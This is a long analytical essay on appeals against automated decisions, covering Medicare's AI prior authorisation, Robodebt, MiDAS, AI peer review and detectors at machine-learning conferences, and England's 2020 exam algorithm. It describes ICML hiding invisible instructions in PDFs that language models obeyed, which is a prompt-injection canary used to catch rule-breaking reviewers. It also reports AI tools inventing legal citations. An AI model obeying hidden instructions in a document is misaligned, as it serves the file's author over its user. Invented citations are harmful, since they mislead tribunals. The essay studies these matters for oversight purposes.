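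It is less clear how many denials were wrong. EFF says that two companies alone denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, while Terzo, using the same release of records, reports 5,944 denials by two vendors. They may be counting different companies or periods, and neither figure is a safe basis for a denial rate until someone reconciles them. In Texas, companies approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis relayed by AASM, a sleep medicine association. Human review therefore reversed more than half of the initial refusals. Neither EFF nor Hanson reports how many patients have appealed or won.

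Use of the affected services fell by about 20% compared with other states in the first six months, according to a research letter in the medical journal JAMA described in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing treatments had been wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may have stopped filing requests. Their patients wouldn't appear in any count of denials or appeals, so even a careful review of WISeR's refusals would miss them.

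Hanson notes that the warning letters don't show whether anyone lost care they needed. The evidence of delay is better. In April, 16 hospitals in Washington State said that procedures they once completed in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that doctors there told the Seattle Times that appeals can take weeks. Someone who wins such an appeal gets the injection but has still spent those weeks in pain, and back pay can't make up for that.

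### Robodebt: rulings that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme, though it did not use AI, is a clear example of appeals that identified an error but failed to stop it. From 2015 the government used tax records to find welfare recipients who might have under-reported their income. When it found a mismatch, it averaged the recipient's income over the period the employer had reported.

Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, loses the job and claims a benefit for the remaining 16 fortnights of the year. While on the benefit, she correctly reports that she has no income. If the tax record shows only her total for the year, A$13,000, it averages out to A$500 a fortnight. The scheme would treat this as income she had concealed while on the benefit. She would then have to prove otherwise, and if she couldn't, the department would claim back the supposed overpayment,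 often with a 10% "recovery fee".

The law required the department to use people's actual earnings in each fortnight. Kyrou (2024), the judge who heads the country's federal review tribunal, recounts in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the department's own lawyers had said so in December 2014, before the scheme began.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal's predecessor, ruled that averaging was unlawful. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department didn't attend, and its written reply left two questions unanswered. Carney ruled the same way four more times that year, The Canberra Times reports. Tribunal members questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022. They accepted averaging in about 114 others, but the royal commission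 found that they hadn't examined the relevant law in those cases.

Each ruling cancelled or reduced one person's debt but left the averaging method in place. First-level hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions, so other recipients couldn't cite them. The department could have appealed to the second level, whose decisions were usually public, but it never did. Its lawyers found no legal error in the rulings they reviewed. The department took this as a reason not to appeal, when it should have stopped averaging. A May 2018 recommendation against appealing included a warning that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

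The department also didn't mention the adverse rulings in later cases, although its duty to litigate fairly required it to. The department felt free to continue because some tribunal members still accepted averaging. The law required its most senior official to take account of tribunal decisions, but nobody told the department's leadership about them. The manager of the branch that handled welfare appeals told the royal commission that she had never read the key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily (2023). She said that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 per person.

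Few victims of the Robodebt scheme appealed. Carney, quoted by the University of Sydney (2023), says the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. By the time it ended in 2020, it had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Australia has since replaced the tribunal and changed the rules. The new tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications. Its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that show up in its cases. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing. A panel of senior members can hear a case that raises a wider issue, and other members must usually consider the panel's ruling in similar cases. The government has also revived a council that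 monitors administrative decisions. It had stopped funding the council just as Robodebt began.

Kyrou is confident that these changes would have stopped the scheme. After Carney's first ruling, he says, the tribunal's president could have sent the next case that raised the same issue to the senior panel. But he concedes that the department could have avoided a panel decision by offering to settle. Each settlement would again have helped one person and kept the method hidden.

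A later dispute suggests that publication may not be enough either. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated debts affected by income apportionment, another method of assigning wages to particular fortnights. Two months later the department announced it would review those debts according to its own reading of the law, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman records. The department may have had good legal arguments, but an agency that disagrees with a ruling should ask a court to decide, because otherwise the agency's own view of the law applies to everyone who doesn't appeal.

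### MiDAS: an error rate that nobody measured in time

Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS automatically accused tens of thousands of people of wrongfully taking unemployment benefits. The state demanded the money back with fines and 400% interest, and more than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy, according to Michigan Public. An audit found that 93% of the system's flags were wrong, The Contrarian reports.

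With an error rate that high, even a tiny random check would have revealed the problem. A supervisor who picked 20 accusations at random in the first month could have expected to find 18 or 19 of them wrong. To check them, she would have needed only what the people had earned and what they had told the agency.

The state finalised a $20 million settlement in 2024, about nine years after the period it covered. The settlement was for about 3,000 people whom the state had wrongly accused, an average of less than $7,000 each before any legal costs. If the audit's error rate applied to even 20,000 of the accusations, 18,600 would have been false, about six times the number in the settlement. Some of the other people may have got their money back in another way, but a lawsuit that ends nine years later is a poor way to find everyone who was wrongly accused.

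Michigan should test its new AI check of food assistance in the same way. An official said that about 1,500 of its reviews had found more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, or roughly $100 per review, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors were real. States with payment error rates above 6% will have to pay part of the programme's cost, and Michigan's rate was nearly 10% last year, so the state has a strong financial reason to act on the flags. It should have people recheck a random sample from the original documents and publish how often the tool was wrong.

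### Finding the people who didn't appeal

When the allowance applicant wins, the agency should have to look for everyone else with the same problem. The reviewer therefore has to record why the refusal was wrong, in enough detail for the agency to search its logs. "Sub-agent passed on a total that included an excluded payment" is specific enough, while "appeal allowed" is not. The agency should first stop the agent from refusing anyone else on that basis. It can then search for past refusals with the same kind of hand-off, recalculate each one and pay those who qualify. They shouldn't have to apply, since most don't know anything went wrong.

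The search will also find people whose income is over the limit even without the back payment. Checking 3,680 refusals would take one official about 15 weeks at ten minutes a file. If the same people appealed separately and each case took four hours, the official would need more than seven years.

Agencies object that they need to be able to close cases. This concern is fair when a correction would hurt someone, such as a person who was overpaid through no fault of her own and has spent the money, but it is a weak reason for an agency to keep money it owes. An agency can therefore reopen cases in people's favour and leave the others closed unless it suspects fraud.

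Settlements should also trigger a search for similar cases. Otherwise an agency can avoid the search by paying whoever complains, as Robodebt's managers could have done. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the four Australian agencies it examined could do more with data about tribunal cases, particularly those that ended in a settlement. It recommends quarterly reports to senior staff that include how often the tribunal overturns decisions, how many cases are settled or withdrawn, and what the rulings have in common. The Robodebt commission also wanted the benefits agency to identify tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and alert senior officials to them.

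A search can find only the kind of mistake that somebody has already discovered. Random audits can find other kinds and show how many mistakes there are. Suppose the 4,000 wrong refusals are among 20,000 refusals in a year. If the agency counts only successful appeals, it will report 320 errors, or 1.6%. If officials decide 400 randomly chosen refusals afresh, they should find about 80 wrong ones, or 20%. The true rate probably lies between 16% and 24%, which would mean between 3,200 and 4,800 wrong refusals. At half an hour per case, the audit would take one official five weeks.

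The audit has to include cases that nobody appealed. An outside body should run it or at least check the results, because an agency that finds a 20% error rate may be tempted to call it a documentation problem. After correcting the agent, the agency can repeat the audit to see whether the correction worked.

Sometimes every decision follows the agency's rule, but the rule itself is wrong. Audits that check decisions against the rule won't reveal this, so groups need a way to challenge the system. An organisation should be able to argue that averaging income is unlawful without first proving what one student earned in each fortnight, and a court should be able to stop the method for everyone.

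But a group can only work with the evidence it has. The Australian government settled a class action over Robodebt in November 2020. The settlement was appealed in September 2024, after the royal commission uncovered documents that the lawyers hadn't received during the case. According to a law firm's timeline copied by the blog North Coast Voices, the documents showed that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. EFF likewise had to sue to find out how WISeR worked, and it was not yet representing any patient in a challenge to a denial. Groups could challenge decisions more effectively if agencies published their audit results and error rates by type of decision without a lawsuit.

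They also need money and lawyers. The Contrarian mentions Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who defeated an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care in Arkansas, and observes that one lawyer can't keep up with systems that spread across the country. The royal commission wanted the Australian government to consider this work when it next reviewed legal aid funding.

### When AI writes the appeal

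Language models could help raise the appeal rate, which at 10% is the lowest number in the calculation. A model can explain a refusal letter, point out that the rule excludes back payments and draft an objection in good German or English for someone who writes neither well. If such help raised the appeal rate in the invented batch to 30% and the success rate stayed the same, appeals would correct 960 refusals instead of 320.

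They would also generate 1,200 cases instead of 400. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) reports that language models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. The workload of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears workplace disputes, grew by 70% in three years, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. Besides AI, the commission names tight budgets, staffing problems and more people representing themselves as causes, according to Bainbridge's *AI is creating more work for Australia’s workplace tribunal*. These causes are hard to separate, since a free drafting tool may lead someone to go without a lawyer.

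Tomlinson and Meers (2026) point out in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* that a rise in cases may mean people have better access to justice, but that tribunals have limited resources to deal with it. If waiting times double, the new appellants get a hearing, but those who would have appealed anyway wait twice as long. The number of cases therefore matters less than how many of the new ones have merit and how long each takes.

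AI can make each case slower to handle. The Next Web describes AI-assisted filings that are longer and less accurate than what a person would have written alone. If a model turns "You counted my back payment" into 12 pages about procedural fairness, the reviewer has to search for the only sentence they need. The model may also cite decisions that don't exist, as happened in the Quebec arbitration, and an appellant without a lawyer is unlikely to notice.

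A tribunal could limit the damage with a short form on which people state which figure or finding is wrong, what the right one is and which document shows it. People could still use AI to fill it in, and the form would keep their answers to the point. It should also have room for other information, because a hardship case may not fit the questions. Rejecting appeals just because AI wrote them would be a mistake, since it would mostly hurt people who can't write a good appeal themselves.

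The agency can do more than the tribunal to reduce the tribunal's caseload. If the agency's AI agent wrongly refuses 4,000 people for the same reason, AI tools may soon help many of them appeal, and the tribunal will have to decide the same question hundreds of times. An agency that searches for similar cases after the first successful appeal would settle most of them before the people affected appeal. A tribunal could encourage this by charging the agency, and never the appellant, for each further case the agency loses on a point it has already lost.

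## Contesting AI reviews and AI detectors in science

Researchers who lose a place at a conference usually can't appeal to a tribunal. The conference's chairs write the rules, apply them and hear most complaints. This matters a lot in computer science, where conferences review full papers and can count for as much as journals. These conferences also receive more papers than they can easily review. Submissions to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, grew from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

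An author may want to contest two different uses of AI. AI can write a review of a paper or assist the person who writes one. Organisers can also use an AI detector or a hidden test as evidence that an author or reviewer broke the rules on using AI. After a bad review, authors can submit the paper elsewhere, but a finding of misconduct can damage their reputation wherever they go next.

### An extra review written by AI

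The AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review, alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system assessed each paper in five stages, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

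The authors knew which review came from AI, so they were better informed than Britain's asylum claimants. The organisers also kept logs and the report from each stage, so they could trace a false claim to its source. The system gave no score or recommendation, and it didn't replace any human reviewer.

The weak point was that some authors saw the AI review too late to reply. Senior committee members could use it when they decided which papers to promote to a second phase. Only authors whose papers were promoted could respond to it before the final decision. The others first saw it when they learned that their paper had been rejected. If the review contained a false report of an error in a proof, and a busy committee member believed it, these authors couldn't correct it in time.

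It's hard to say how often this happened. In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. Only 129 of the questionnaires about AI reviews came from the senior members and area chairs who recommend decisions, so the survey is weak evidence of how they used the reviews.

About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't. They rated the AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and overemphasize minor points. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the system was poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance. Nearly half of the reviewers and committee members said it had missed something a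 human would probably have caught.

Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in copies of published papers. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single request to the same kind of model. This result supports using the system as an additional reader. The test doesn't show how often the system reports errors that aren't there, and those are the reports an author would want to contest.

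When the planted error concerned a paper's significance, the stage that assessed significance caught it 53% of the time, but the final review mentioned it only 45% of the time. An author or committee member who sees only the final review, and not the stage reports, can't know what the system found but left out.

A conference could fix the timing by letting all authors send a few lines about factual errors in the AI review before anyone uses it. Committee members would have to read thousands of these replies, though a strict word limit would help. The conference could also keep the AI's comments from the people who decide. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues describe an AI tool that commented on papers before ICML's submission deadline and showed its comments only to each paper's authors, who could ignore bad advice without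 having to persuade anyone that it was bad.

### When human reviewers use AI

Authors are in a weaker position when a human reviewer uses AI privately, because the review carries no label. ICML 2026 gave them some say in advance by letting them require all their reviewers to avoid language models. Authors chose this for 7,041 of the 23,918 papers in the main track. The other papers could also go to reviewers under a permissive policy, who could use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish their own text, but still had to judge the paper and draft the review themselves.

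*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the policy affected the outcome. The researchers moved a random 10% of the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted the permissive policy to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers that moved and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6. In a second comparison, 940 papers each had some reviewers randomly assigned to the ban and others to the permissive policy. Scores under the two policies differed by an average of 0.002 points. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer.

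Allowing limited help therefore doesn't seem to have made reviewing harsher or more lenient overall. Individual papers may still have gained or lost, since opposite effects cancel out in an average. The experiment also compared two policies, and many reviewers didn't follow theirs. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one use that it prohibited. Many blamed their workload or said they didn't know which uses were allowed.

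An author who asked for human-only reviews can't tell whether she got them, but she can check what a review says. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, told authors who received a review with invented references or false claims to send a confidential message to the area chairs, the researchers who oversee reviewing for a group of papers. The author has to supply the evidence, but she knows her paper better than anyone and doesn't have to prove who or what wrote the review.

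### Whether admitting to AI work costs a paper its place

Conferences also increasingly ask authors to disclose their own use of AI. ICLR 2027 requires every paper to include a section on this. An AI reviewer that reads the section might score a paper lower because its authors were honest about using AI.

In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. They replaced only the text of the disclosure section, using up to nine versions. These ranged from no AI use to an AI that did everything, with intermediate versions such as help with writing or code and an AI agent that ran the experiments. Six AI models then rated the papers, producing 23,652 reviews.

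No model gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that AI had helped with writing, code or research. All six marked papers down when it said that AI had done everything. Three gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' supervision: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. The largest drop was about half a point on a ten-point scale.

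Half a point can decide whether a paper is accepted if many papers have similar scores. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the best 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings. When only one accepted paper disclosed an agent's work, these three models rejected it 8 to 18 percentage points more often than when they simply reread it, though one of the five results behind that range wasn't statistically significant. With Jev, the increase in rejections also depended on how the organisers used its output. The increase was 13 points if they used its most likely rating, but 77 points if they averaged its probabilities into a finer score, because many accepted papers then lay just above the cut-off.

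A reviewer may have good reason to be wary of experiments run by an agent, but Leysen and colleagues argue that this wariness should lead the reviewer to examine the data and code. These models lowered their ratings without checking either. The argument seems right, at least for a reviewer that has already read the experiments. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences collect the statements but don't show them to an AI reviewer.

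The study is preliminary. It used one wording for each level of AI use, ran the models with little reasoning and included no OpenAI model or human reviewer. No real conference is known to leave decisions to a single AI rating, and AAAI's system gave no ratings. Human reviewers may not be neutral either. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary of Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, human reviewers rated weak papers lower if a detector found AI text in them, but didn't do the same with strong papers.

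An author has almost no way to discover such a penalty, because a low rating comes with ordinary criticisms of the paper. The conference could test for it by having the AI review the paper again without the statement. It would need to run each version several times, because most of the models changed their rating for at least a tenth of the papers when they reviewed the same text twice.

### ICML's hidden instructions

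In 2026, three conferences acted against people who had broken rules on AI, each using a different kind of evidence. ICML's case concerned reviewers who were banned from using language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the organisers caught them. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review. A person wouldn't see the instruction, but most language models followed it when given the file. If the reviewer pasted in the model's text, the phrases came with it. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only reporting it.

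The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model, and deleted those reviews. Among these people were 398 "reciprocal reviewers", authors who had to review other people's papers in return for submitting their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers these authors were responsible for, about 2% of all submissions.

The test checked whether a review contained the phrases. If it did, the organisers inferred that the reviewer had given the paper to a language model and used some of its output. *On Violations* puts the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban at 0.0001, which makes the chance for any single review about two in a billion. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) explains that the phrases have to be random because a reviewer might write a more natural phrase by coincidence and be wrongly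 flagged.

Coincidence is therefore not a plausible defence, but a finding could still be unfair in other ways. The figure can't show whether the reviewer used the model for one sentence or the entire review, or whether a colleague who helped with the review used it without telling them. The organisers accept part of this, saying they don't judge the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews. Under a complete ban, even one sentence breaks the rule, though it may not deserve the same penalty as an entire review.

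The method also missed most violations. It flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, while 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted to breaking it. The first figure counts reviews and the second counts reviewers, and the survey left out people who had already been caught, but the gap is far too large to be explained by these differences. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, especially since people knew about the hidden text for almost the whole review period. The missed violations make the penalties uneven, but they don't make any individual finding less reliable.

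The organisers had good reasons to act. Reviewers had explicitly agreed to the ban, and ICML hadn't assigned it to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy. Many authors had asked for the ban, and ignoring violations would have made their choice meaningless. Some of the reviewers later wrote in to accept responsibility.

The penalty is harder to defend for co-authors. A paper could be rejected because one of its authors had misused a language model while reviewing someone else's work. Under ICML's policy, only the reviewer could see which rule applied to them, so their co-authors couldn't check whether they were under the ban, let alone whether they were following it. This weakens one possible argument for joint penalties, that they give a team a reason to choose a conscientious reviewer. The announcement doesn't mention an appeal. ICML could have excluded the reviewer from the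 next conference and let the paper continue, though this would have weakened the deterrent this year.

### How NeurIPS used a detector

The position paper track of NeurIPS 2026, for papers that argue for a view rather than report results, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves. They could use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes to the text, and they had to state how they had used it.

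To enforce the rule, NeurIPS used Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram divides a paper into passages, normally of 250 to 350 words, and flags those it estimates have a probability above 0.75 of containing AI-generated text. A paper's score is the share of its text in flagged passages, so a paper can score 100% even if AI wrote only part of each passage. When 28% of the 969 papers scored 100%, the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words. This lowered the scores and made it less likely that a few AI-generated sentences would cause a long stretch of text to be flagged.

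They rejected 178 papers without an ordinary appeal, and asked the authors of another 123 to prove that they had followed the rule:

| Score | What else counted | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | Nothing | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or said nothing about it | 22 | Rejected |
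| 80% to 90% | Nothing | 123 | Rejected unless the authors proved compliance |

The second row is hard on co-authors. Suppose two papers each score 85%. One team can defend its paper, but the other can't, because one of its members also wrote a different paper that NeurIPS rejected. That connection may justify a closer look, but it's a poor reason to refuse to hear the other authors.

The third row has a different problem. If the detector is wrong, authors will truthfully deny using AI, and their denial will make rejection more likely. The chairs' lower threshold for authors who deny using AI is understandable, though, because someone who lets AI write half a paper and denies it has broken two rules.

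The 123 groups of authors had until 15 June to submit an online copy of their paper with its version history. They had to identify the last version before AI was used, the version after its main edits and the final version, and show that AI hadn't added any substantive content. The published rule had called for a statement, not a version history, so authors who had worked offline or deleted old drafts might have had nothing to submit. Authors who hadn't used AI had no AI-edited version to identify. The chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence.

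NeurIPS openly put the burden of proof on authors. The chairs argue that fluent AI text can depart from what the authors meant, leaving unpaid reviewers to check whether anyone stands behind it, so authors who let AI do more of the writing should keep records of how they did it. The chairs also say that they couldn't rely on declarations because there were so many apparent violations, and that they chose cautious thresholds because the rule was partly ambiguous. This is a reasonable case for asking authors to keep records in future, but a weaker one for penalising people who didn't know they would need them.

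### Why a low false-positive rate isn't enough

NeurIPS cites audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly identify about one human-written paper in the whole track as AI-generated. But the rule allowed some use of AI, so a detector can be right that AI shaped the text even when the author did nothing wrong.

Invented numbers show how much this can matter:

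| What the authors did | Papers | Share flagged | Papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 600 | 0.1% | About 1 |
| Used AI only as the rule allows | 250 | 8% | 20 |
| Had AI write the paper | 150 | 80% | 120 |

The detector flags about 141 papers, and about 21 of their authors followed the rule. They make up 15% of the people accused, even though the false-positive rate for human text is only 0.1%. The result depends almost entirely on the middle row of the table, which the usual audits of detectors don't measure.

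The NeurIPS chairs tested Pangram on ten 100-word passages from papers published in 2022, before ChatGPT, after having a language model edit them in various ways. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible edits and none of the permissible ones. This is encouraging, but ten passages are very few. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of permissible edits would still get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

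A high threshold helps because one wrongly flagged passage won't push a paper over it. It helps less if the mistakes have a common cause. For example, if an author has the same program polish every paragraph, the detector may wrongly flag them all.

Evidence from peer reviews is more worrying. Saha and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that the detectors often classified human reviews as AI-written after a language model had polished them. Even a low error rate could lead to hundreds of false accusations at a large conference.

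ICML's own figures are hard to interpret because nobody can tell from a review's text alone why a detector flagged it. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on 500 reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban, and it classified only 48% as human-written. Some reviewers had certainly broken the ban. But the detector may also have made mistakes or picked up inadvertent AI use, for instance through a grammar checker, which ICML's rule allowed.

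The error can also go the other way. An author who has AI invent the argument and then rewrites it by hand has broken the spirit of the NeurIPS rule, and the detector may find nothing. A score can help chairs decide which papers to look at, but to learn whether an author broke a rule about how to write, they need evidence of how she wrote. (The same gap exists when teachers accuse students on the strength of a detector.)

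### ICLR's check of invented references

ICLR 2026 used detectors more cautiously. It ran two of them on all its reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written. The area chairs treated these flags as one sign among others of a poor review. For papers, ICLR had announced that it would act only if an area chair or a more senior colleague found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

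In its retrospective, ICLR describes how it looked for invented references. Software extracted the references from each paper and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software made many mistakes. For example, it might not find a real paper if authors had translated the title from another language. An area chair therefore checked the flagged references and the programme chairs checked them again, so at least three people looked at each paper. ICLR rejected the papers with confirmed invented references and let their authors appeal.

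The check tested whether a cited work existed and whether its details were badly wrong. ICLR held authors responsible for everything in their paper, whether or not they used AI, so it only had to show that they had submitted the reference, not that a language model had invented it.

This also made an appeal easy. ICLR first had to establish that the cited work didn't exist, and any co-author could then refute the finding by linking to it, whereas a NeurIPS author had to reconstruct how she wrote an entire paper. However, the method requires more work from the organisers, and it doesn't detect AI-written papers whose references are real.

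ICLR's penalty may still be too severe in some cases. If one careless author includes a single invented reference among 60, all the authors lose their place. The chairs regard invented references as a breach of the code of ethics, and a reader who finds one has reason to doubt the rest of the paper. But a correction and a warning would seem enough for a single reference that the argument doesn't depend on.

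### What co-authors could do, and what came of appeals

The differences between the three procedures are easier to see side by side:

| | ICML | NeurIPS position papers | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Two planted phrases in a review | Share of the text in passages flagged as AI-generated | Whether cited works exist |
| Inferred | The reviewer used a model's output | AI did more than edit the paper | The authors didn't check their references |
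| Burden of proof | On the conference | On the authors once the score was high enough | On the conference |
| Co-authors' options | No appeal announced | None in ordinary cases for 178 papers; version history for 123 | Appeal, for instance with proof that the work exists |

ICML had the strongest evidence, and ICLR's procedure was the easiest to contest. NeurIPS drew the boldest inference from its measurement and was the only one to make authors prove they had followed the rule. This is backwards, because people most need an appeal when the evidence against them is least certain.

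None of the three seems to have published the outcomes of its appeals or complaints. NeurIPS announced its decisions before the deadline for submitting evidence. ICLR's retrospective mentions the appeal channel but not how many authors used it or how many succeeded. In 2025, the organisers of the same NeurIPS track had said they were considering a public appeals process because judgements about position papers are more subjective than usual.

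The outcomes of the 123 NeurIPS cases would be especially useful, and the chairs could publish the number of appeals, withdrawals and reversals without identifying anyone. If 40 groups of authors proved that they had complied, that would show that a score between 80% and 90% is poor evidence of a violation. If only a few did, the result would be harder to interpret, because some honest authors might have lacked a version history or withdrawn their paper.

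If a conference sets a paper aside during an appeal while reviewing the others, its authors may win too late to get a place. Conferences could keep reviewing contested papers, but this uses the reviewers' time that the rules were meant to save. ICLR's check suggests a compromise, since an area chair can settle a dispute about a reference in minutes.

In the survey by Kim and colleagues, some reviewers wanted a complete ban on AI use because they expected any permitted use to grow. Others thought rules nobody can enforce mainly "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Many proposed judging reviewers by the quality of the reviews they sign. Disputes would then be about whether a review is wrong, which both sides can examine, rather than how the reviewer wrote it.

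Another proposal was to give reviewers an official language model that keeps a record. NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* is trying this in 2026 with consenting reviewers and authors, logging everything the reviewers type and everything the model answers. With such a log, a conference wouldn't have to guess from the finished text what AI had contributed. The log can clear a reviewer who used only the official tool, but it won't show whether a reviewer used another model in private.

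### Applying for research money

Grant applicants generally know less than conference authors about the use of AI in review. At the US Department of Transportation, they may never learn that software checked their background, and in the EU it isn't clear whether they would learn that an expert used AI to assess their bid. UK Research and Innovation has avoided the problem so far by testing AI only on past applications, but applicants will need to know more if it starts using AI on live ones.

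The right to object matters more in grant review than at a conference. A rejected paper can go to another conference within months, but a research group may have only one national funder and one call a year. Proposals also contain unpublished ideas, so applicants have a legitimate interest in whether a reviewer has copied their proposal into a commercial chatbot. ICML let authors refuse this in advance, and a funder could give applicants the same choice.

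What an applicant should receive depends on what the AI does. If it writes an assessment, the funder could label the assessment as AI-written and send it to her before the panel meets, which would avoid the gap in AAAI's first phase. If it decides which proposals experts read, an applicant whose proposal it rejects needs to know that no expert read hers, and a person should look at a sample of the rejected proposals. If it searches for suspicious connections, she needs to see any it finds. A scientist can show within a day that the investor in a particular fund is someone else with her name, but only if someone tells her about the fund.

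Funders also have to plan for appeals that succeed. A fresh assessment may conclude that an applicant deserved a grant after the call's budget has gone to other projects. Taking money back from another researcher would be unfair and probably unlawful. The funder could hold back a small part of each budget until the deadline for objections has passed, or pay for successful appeals out of the next call.

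## Contesting automated grades and misconduct findings in education

A pupil usually gets one grade in a subject, and a university place may depend on it, whereas researchers can send a rejected paper to another conference. Many grades are also relative, so correcting one person's result can change someone else's.

### England's exam algorithm of 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, instead used a statistical model, not an AI agent, to award A levels, the grades English universities mostly use to select students. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got, and ranked the students in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the model then predicted how many of each grade a school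 would have earned in a subject, using the school's past results adjusted for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams. The teachers' ranking determined who got which grade.

If the model predicted two A*s (the top grade) and five As for a class of 20, the student ranked third got an A, even if her teachers were certain she would have earned an A*. For groups of fewer than 15, where past results are a poor guide, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades.

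Of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1% were lower than the teachers had proposed. Ofqual reports that 35.6% fell by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, while only 2.2% rose. The regulator had good reasons not to accept the teachers' grades unchanged. Those grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and students with strict teachers would have lost out because some schools were more generous than others.

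Ofqual had tested the model on results from 2019. In 51 of 55 subjects, it predicted more than 90% of students' grades to within one grade. But by this measure, a prediction counts as accurate even if a student got a B when she needed an A for her university place.

Such a student couldn't prove the model wrong. It had predicted her class's grades, and her coursework couldn't show that the class would have earned three A*s instead of two. Only the exam could have shown what she would have achieved. Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020) told students that they couldn't appeal against their teachers' grade or ranking, because nobody was better placed than the teachers to judge. Moving one student up the ranking would also have moved others down, and they would have needed an appeal too.

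Only schools could appeal. They could argue that the exam board had used the wrong data, or that past results were a poor guide, for instance because a fire had disrupted a year or a student was unusually able for the school. In a statement to a parliamentary committee, Ofqual (2020) estimated that about 0.2% of grades involved bright students at schools with historically weak results. It couldn't tell in advance which of these grades were wrong, so it relied on appeals to find them.

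Schools with small classes also benefited from the model. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said the regulator had known about this problem but found no solution. He still thought the model reduced private schools' advantage compared with using the teachers' grades alone.

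Within days of the results, the authorities abandoned the model and exam boards reissued grades, using the teachers' grade wherever it was higher. More than two-thirds of candidates had at least one A level grade raised, according to *Grading gaps in summer 2020*. The change corrected grades without requiring anyone to appeal, but it also let students of generous teachers keep their advantage.

Taylor concluded that a better algorithm wouldn't have made the results much more acceptable, because students need a chance to affect their grade by showing what they can do. The plan included autumn exams, but for many students those came too late for that year's university places. Ofqual had also published its method in detail, but a student could learn exactly how the model had arrived at her B and still have nothing to submit in an appeal.

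### Machine scoring of US state tests

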